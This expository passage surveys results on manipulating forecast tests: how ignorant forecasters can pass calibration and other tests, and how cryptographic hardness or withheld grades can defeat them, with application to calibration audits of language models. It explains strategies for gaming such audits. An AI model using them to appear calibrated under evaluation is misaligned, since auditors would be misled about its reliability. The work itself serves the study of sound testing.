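Other tests have the same weakness. In *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) consider an auditor who compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. An ignorant forecaster can keep a running total of its forecasts minus the number of rainy days. It forecasts 50% when the total is zero, 100% when it is negative and 0% when it is positive. This keeps the total within 0.5 of zero, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency of rain.

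An auditor might hope to find a cleverer test. It should at least be fair to a true expert, someone who states the actual probabilities of the process that generates the outcomes. A test "passes the truth" if a true expert passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever that process is. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass every such test of fixed length, with the same probability and on every sequence. The proof again uses a minimax theorem:

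1. Treat the test as a game between the forecaster and an adversary who chooses the outcomes. The forecaster wins by passing.
2. Suppose the adversary has to announce a strategy first. The strategy may be random, but a random choice among sequences is itself a process with definite probabilities. The forecaster can state those probabilities, and it then passes with probability at least 1 − ε because the test passes the truth.
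3. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster has a random strategy that does equally well without the announcement.

Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, gives an example in which the winning strategy is easy to see. The forecaster announces a probability for every possible sequence of weather, and passes if the actual sequence was more probable under its forecast than under tosses of a fair coin. Over ten days there are 1,024 sequences, each with a probability of 1/1,024 under the coin. The forecaster picks one sequence at random, gives it a probability of zero, and gives each of the others 1/1,023. It fails only if the weather follows the excluded sequence, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. (The test isn't even fair to all true experts. If the weather really does behave like a fair coin, an expert who says so only ties with the benchmark and fails.)

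Keeping the test secret doesn't necessarily stop an ignorant forecaster from passing. Foster and Vohra point out that if an auditor chooses at random among tests that would each pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, the whole procedure is itself a test that would pass that forecaster. An ignorant forecaster who knows how the auditor chooses can therefore prepare for the procedure as if it were a single test.

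### More data, more access or more knowledge

More data alone does little to help an auditor, even with no fixed limit on the number of rounds. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that a forecaster who knows nothing can still pass any test that would pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, if the test uses only the stated forecasts and the outcomes and must make any rejection within finite time. Shmaya extended this to essentially every test that uses only forecasts and outcomes, even those that never have to reach a decision in finite time.

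The result changes if the forecaster must hand over a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every possible history, including those that never happen. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that some test passes the true theory but cannot be passed by a forecaster who knows nothing. Their proof assumed the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute, but Olszewski and Sandroni later constructed a test without that assumption. The idea is to assign each theory a set of infinite sequences that has probability one under that theory and probability zero under almost every other theory.

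Such a test may take arbitrarily long to reject a forecaster who knows nothing, so no real audit can make full use of it. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni prove that an ignorant forecaster can choose any number of rounds in advance and very probably avoid rejection for that long.

| Information available to the auditor | Fixed number of rounds | Unlimited rounds |
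|---|---|---|
| Stated forecasts and outcomes | An ignorant forecaster can pass | An ignorant forecaster can pass |
| The complete theory as well | An ignorant forecaster can pass | Some tests prevent this |

It helps more if the auditor knows something about the process. Suppose the auditor knows that each day has the same chance of rain, independently of other days, and asks the expert to name that chance in advance. Sandroni's proof then fails, because an adversary could toss a coin to decide whether the chance will be 30% or 70%, and the forecaster isn't allowed to announce this mixture, which doesn't have a single fixed chance of rain.

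Pomatto proves that a reliable test exists exactly when some mixture of the permitted processes is very different from each of them. The auditor can then compare the expert with an imaginary forecaster who starts out ignorant and learns from the data. Suppose it rains on 70 of 100 days, and the imaginary forecaster started by treating every chance of rain as equally plausible. An expert who said 70% every day assigned the actual sequence about nine times as much probability as the imaginary forecaster did, and passes. An expert who said 50% every day assigned it about 1/430 as much as the imaginary forecaster did, and fails.

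Any answer from 60% to 79% would pass, so a random guess would succeed about 19% of the time. After 10,000 days with the same frequency of rain, only answers between about 68.6% and 71.4% would pass, and a random guess would succeed less than 3% of the time. But if the auditor also accepts mixtures of these processes as theories, the ignorant forecaster can again pass reliably. Olszewski and Sandroni's result covers that larger class, because any mixture of its members is also a member.

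An auditor can also drop the requirement that every true expert pass. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) describes a test based on the auditor's own beliefs about which processes are likely. According to those beliefs, the test has a high probability of separating informed experts from uninformed ones. It rejects true experts when the auditor would have quickly learned the probabilities without them.

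Comparing forecasters is easier than certifying one. If at least one of two experts knows the true probabilities, the auditor can identify that expert by checking which of them assigned more probability to the actual outcomes. Without that assumption, the better of the two may still be ignorant. The Brier score has the same limitation, since a score of 0.21 could be poor or the best possible, depending on how predictable the events are.

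### When bluffing takes too much computation

All the ignorant strategies so far can use unlimited computing power. Over n days, the adversary in Sandroni's game has 2^n sequences to choose from, which is more than a billion for n = 30. Some tests may have a fast ignorant strategy, as calibration does for yes-or-no events. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2006) construct a test for which such a strategy would break widely used cryptography.

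Their test reads the sequence of outcomes as a string of zeros and ones that may contain a number m followed by its prime factors:

1. If the string doesn't contain a correct factorisation, the forecaster passes.
2. If it does, the auditor multiplies together the probabilities that the forecaster gave to the actual digits of the factors, as they appeared one by one.
3. The forecaster fails if this product is below ε.

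For example, the outcomes might spell out 15, 5 and 3 in binary as 1111, 101 and 011. A forecaster who said 50% for each of the six digits in the factors gave those digits a combined probability of 1/64, or about 1.6%. With ε = 5%, the forecaster fails. The auditor can multiply the factors and check that they are prime in polynomial time.

A true expert fails only if a correct factorisation appears after the expert gave its factors a probability below ε. Since the expert's probabilities are the real ones, this happens with probability less than ε, so the expert passes with probability above 1 − ε.

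An ignorant forecaster has to pass on every sequence, including those that give a large number m followed by its correct factors. To factor m, someone could enter its digits as past outcomes, ask the forecaster for the probability that the next digit is 1, toss a coin with that bias, enter the result as the next outcome, and repeat until the sequence ends. Each attempt produces the right factors with probability at least ε, and multiplying them shows whether it succeeded. With ε = 5%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is about 0.6%. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for factoring on an ordinary computer, so an efficient ignorant forecaster probably doesn't exist for this test.

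Fortnow and Vohra also give a version that doesn't depend on factoring. Its outcomes encode a conversation in which a powerful prover answers a verifier's random questions to convince it that a statement is true. A forecaster that passes on every sequence can supply the prover's answers, so it could solve every problem in PSPACE. This class, which contains all of NP, consists of the problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though solving them may take much more than polynomial time.

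In *Expressible inspections*, Hu and Shmaya (2013) construct a polynomial-time test that no computer program can pass on every sequence, however long it runs, provided that true experts state only rational probabilities. But they also note that, for each calibration test in the literature, somebody has found a polynomial-time strategy that passes it. So an auditor gets this protection only from a test designed to provide it.

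### Secrets in the data

The factoring test is useless for ordinary weather, because every forecaster passes unless the pattern of rain encodes a factorisation. The test can fail a forecaster only if the process being forecast itself produces solutions to hard problems.

Chung, Lui and Pass (2013) prove a theorem in *Can theories be tested?* that seems to remove the auditor's advantage. If a polynomial-time algorithm generates the outcomes, an uninformed polynomial-time forecaster can, with high probability, pass any polynomial-time test that passes a forecaster who reports the true probabilities.

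This seems to conflict with an example by Fortnow and Vohra, in which a process picks two large primes at random and outputs their product, then the primes. That process is easy to run, but a forecaster that passes the factoring test on it could factor such products, at least on average. If factoring is hard, the theorem cannot apply to a process that chooses the primes first and keeps them secret. It can apply to processes whose next probability anyone could efficiently calculate from the public record, given the right algorithm. Such a process can reveal only factors that were already easy to find.

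The example also shows that an expert may know exactly how a process works and still fail the test. Knowing that the next digits will be the factors of m doesn't help an expert who can't factor m. Among forecasters with limited computing power, those who have been told the factors have an advantage.

### Can an auditor use the hardness of PPAD?

Hazan and Kakade don't discuss auditing, but their theorem suggests a similar defence against ignorant forecasters:

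1. The auditor asks for forecasts over many outcomes and requires fine weak calibration.
2. Unless randomised algorithms can solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time, no efficient deterministic forecaster meets this standard on every sequence.
3. So an efficient forecaster that passes must know something about the outcomes.

Statement 3 doesn't follow from the theorem, which implies only that every efficient forecaster fails on some sequence. An audit uses a single sequence, and an ignorant forecaster may do well on it. In the proof, the simulated players of a hard game react to each forecast, but the correct answers to exam questions are fixed.

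When cases come independently from a fixed source, a forecaster can be nearly calibrated without knowing anything about the individual case, even with many possible outcomes. Suppose a program has to give probabilities for 20 possible diagnoses. It can count how often each one occurs in 5,000 past records and state those frequencies for every new patient, ignoring their symptoms. The errors in its 20 probabilities will typically add up to no more than about 0.05, so the program is nearly calibrated for the whole distribution.

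The theorem also doesn't cover yes-or-no forecasts, and most audits of language models check only those. It doesn't cover forecasters that randomise either, but an auditor could exclude them by requiring each forecast to be public before the outcome is fixed.

If the required precision makes the grid spacing shrink like 1/d, where d is the number of outcomes, Peng's lower bound applies even to a forecaster who learns the true probabilities before every round. A test of polynomial length would therefore fail some true experts too, so an auditor could not treat failure as a sign of ignorance.

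An auditor could still deliberately set a hard game, using cryptographic constructions that provide hard PPAD problems, and then simulate the players. A forecaster who knew a suitable equilibrium could state it in every round. Even then, with 100 actions per player there are 10,000 possible outcomes, and random variation could take up to about 100 million rounds to average out to a total error of 0.01. A pass would be evidence that the forecaster could solve the game or knew the solution. It would not show whether the forecaster's confidence in medical answers is calibrated, just as passing the factoring test does not show whether it knows anything about the weather.

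For exam questions, withholding the grades is a simpler defence. The strategies that work on every sequence all rely on correcting past errors, which a model cannot do if it receives no grades during the audit. Whatever probabilities it states, its expected calibration error would be at least 0.5 in at least one of two cases, when all its answers are right or when all are wrong. To pass reliably, the model or its developer must already know something about how often its answers are right, even if that is only the overall 70%.
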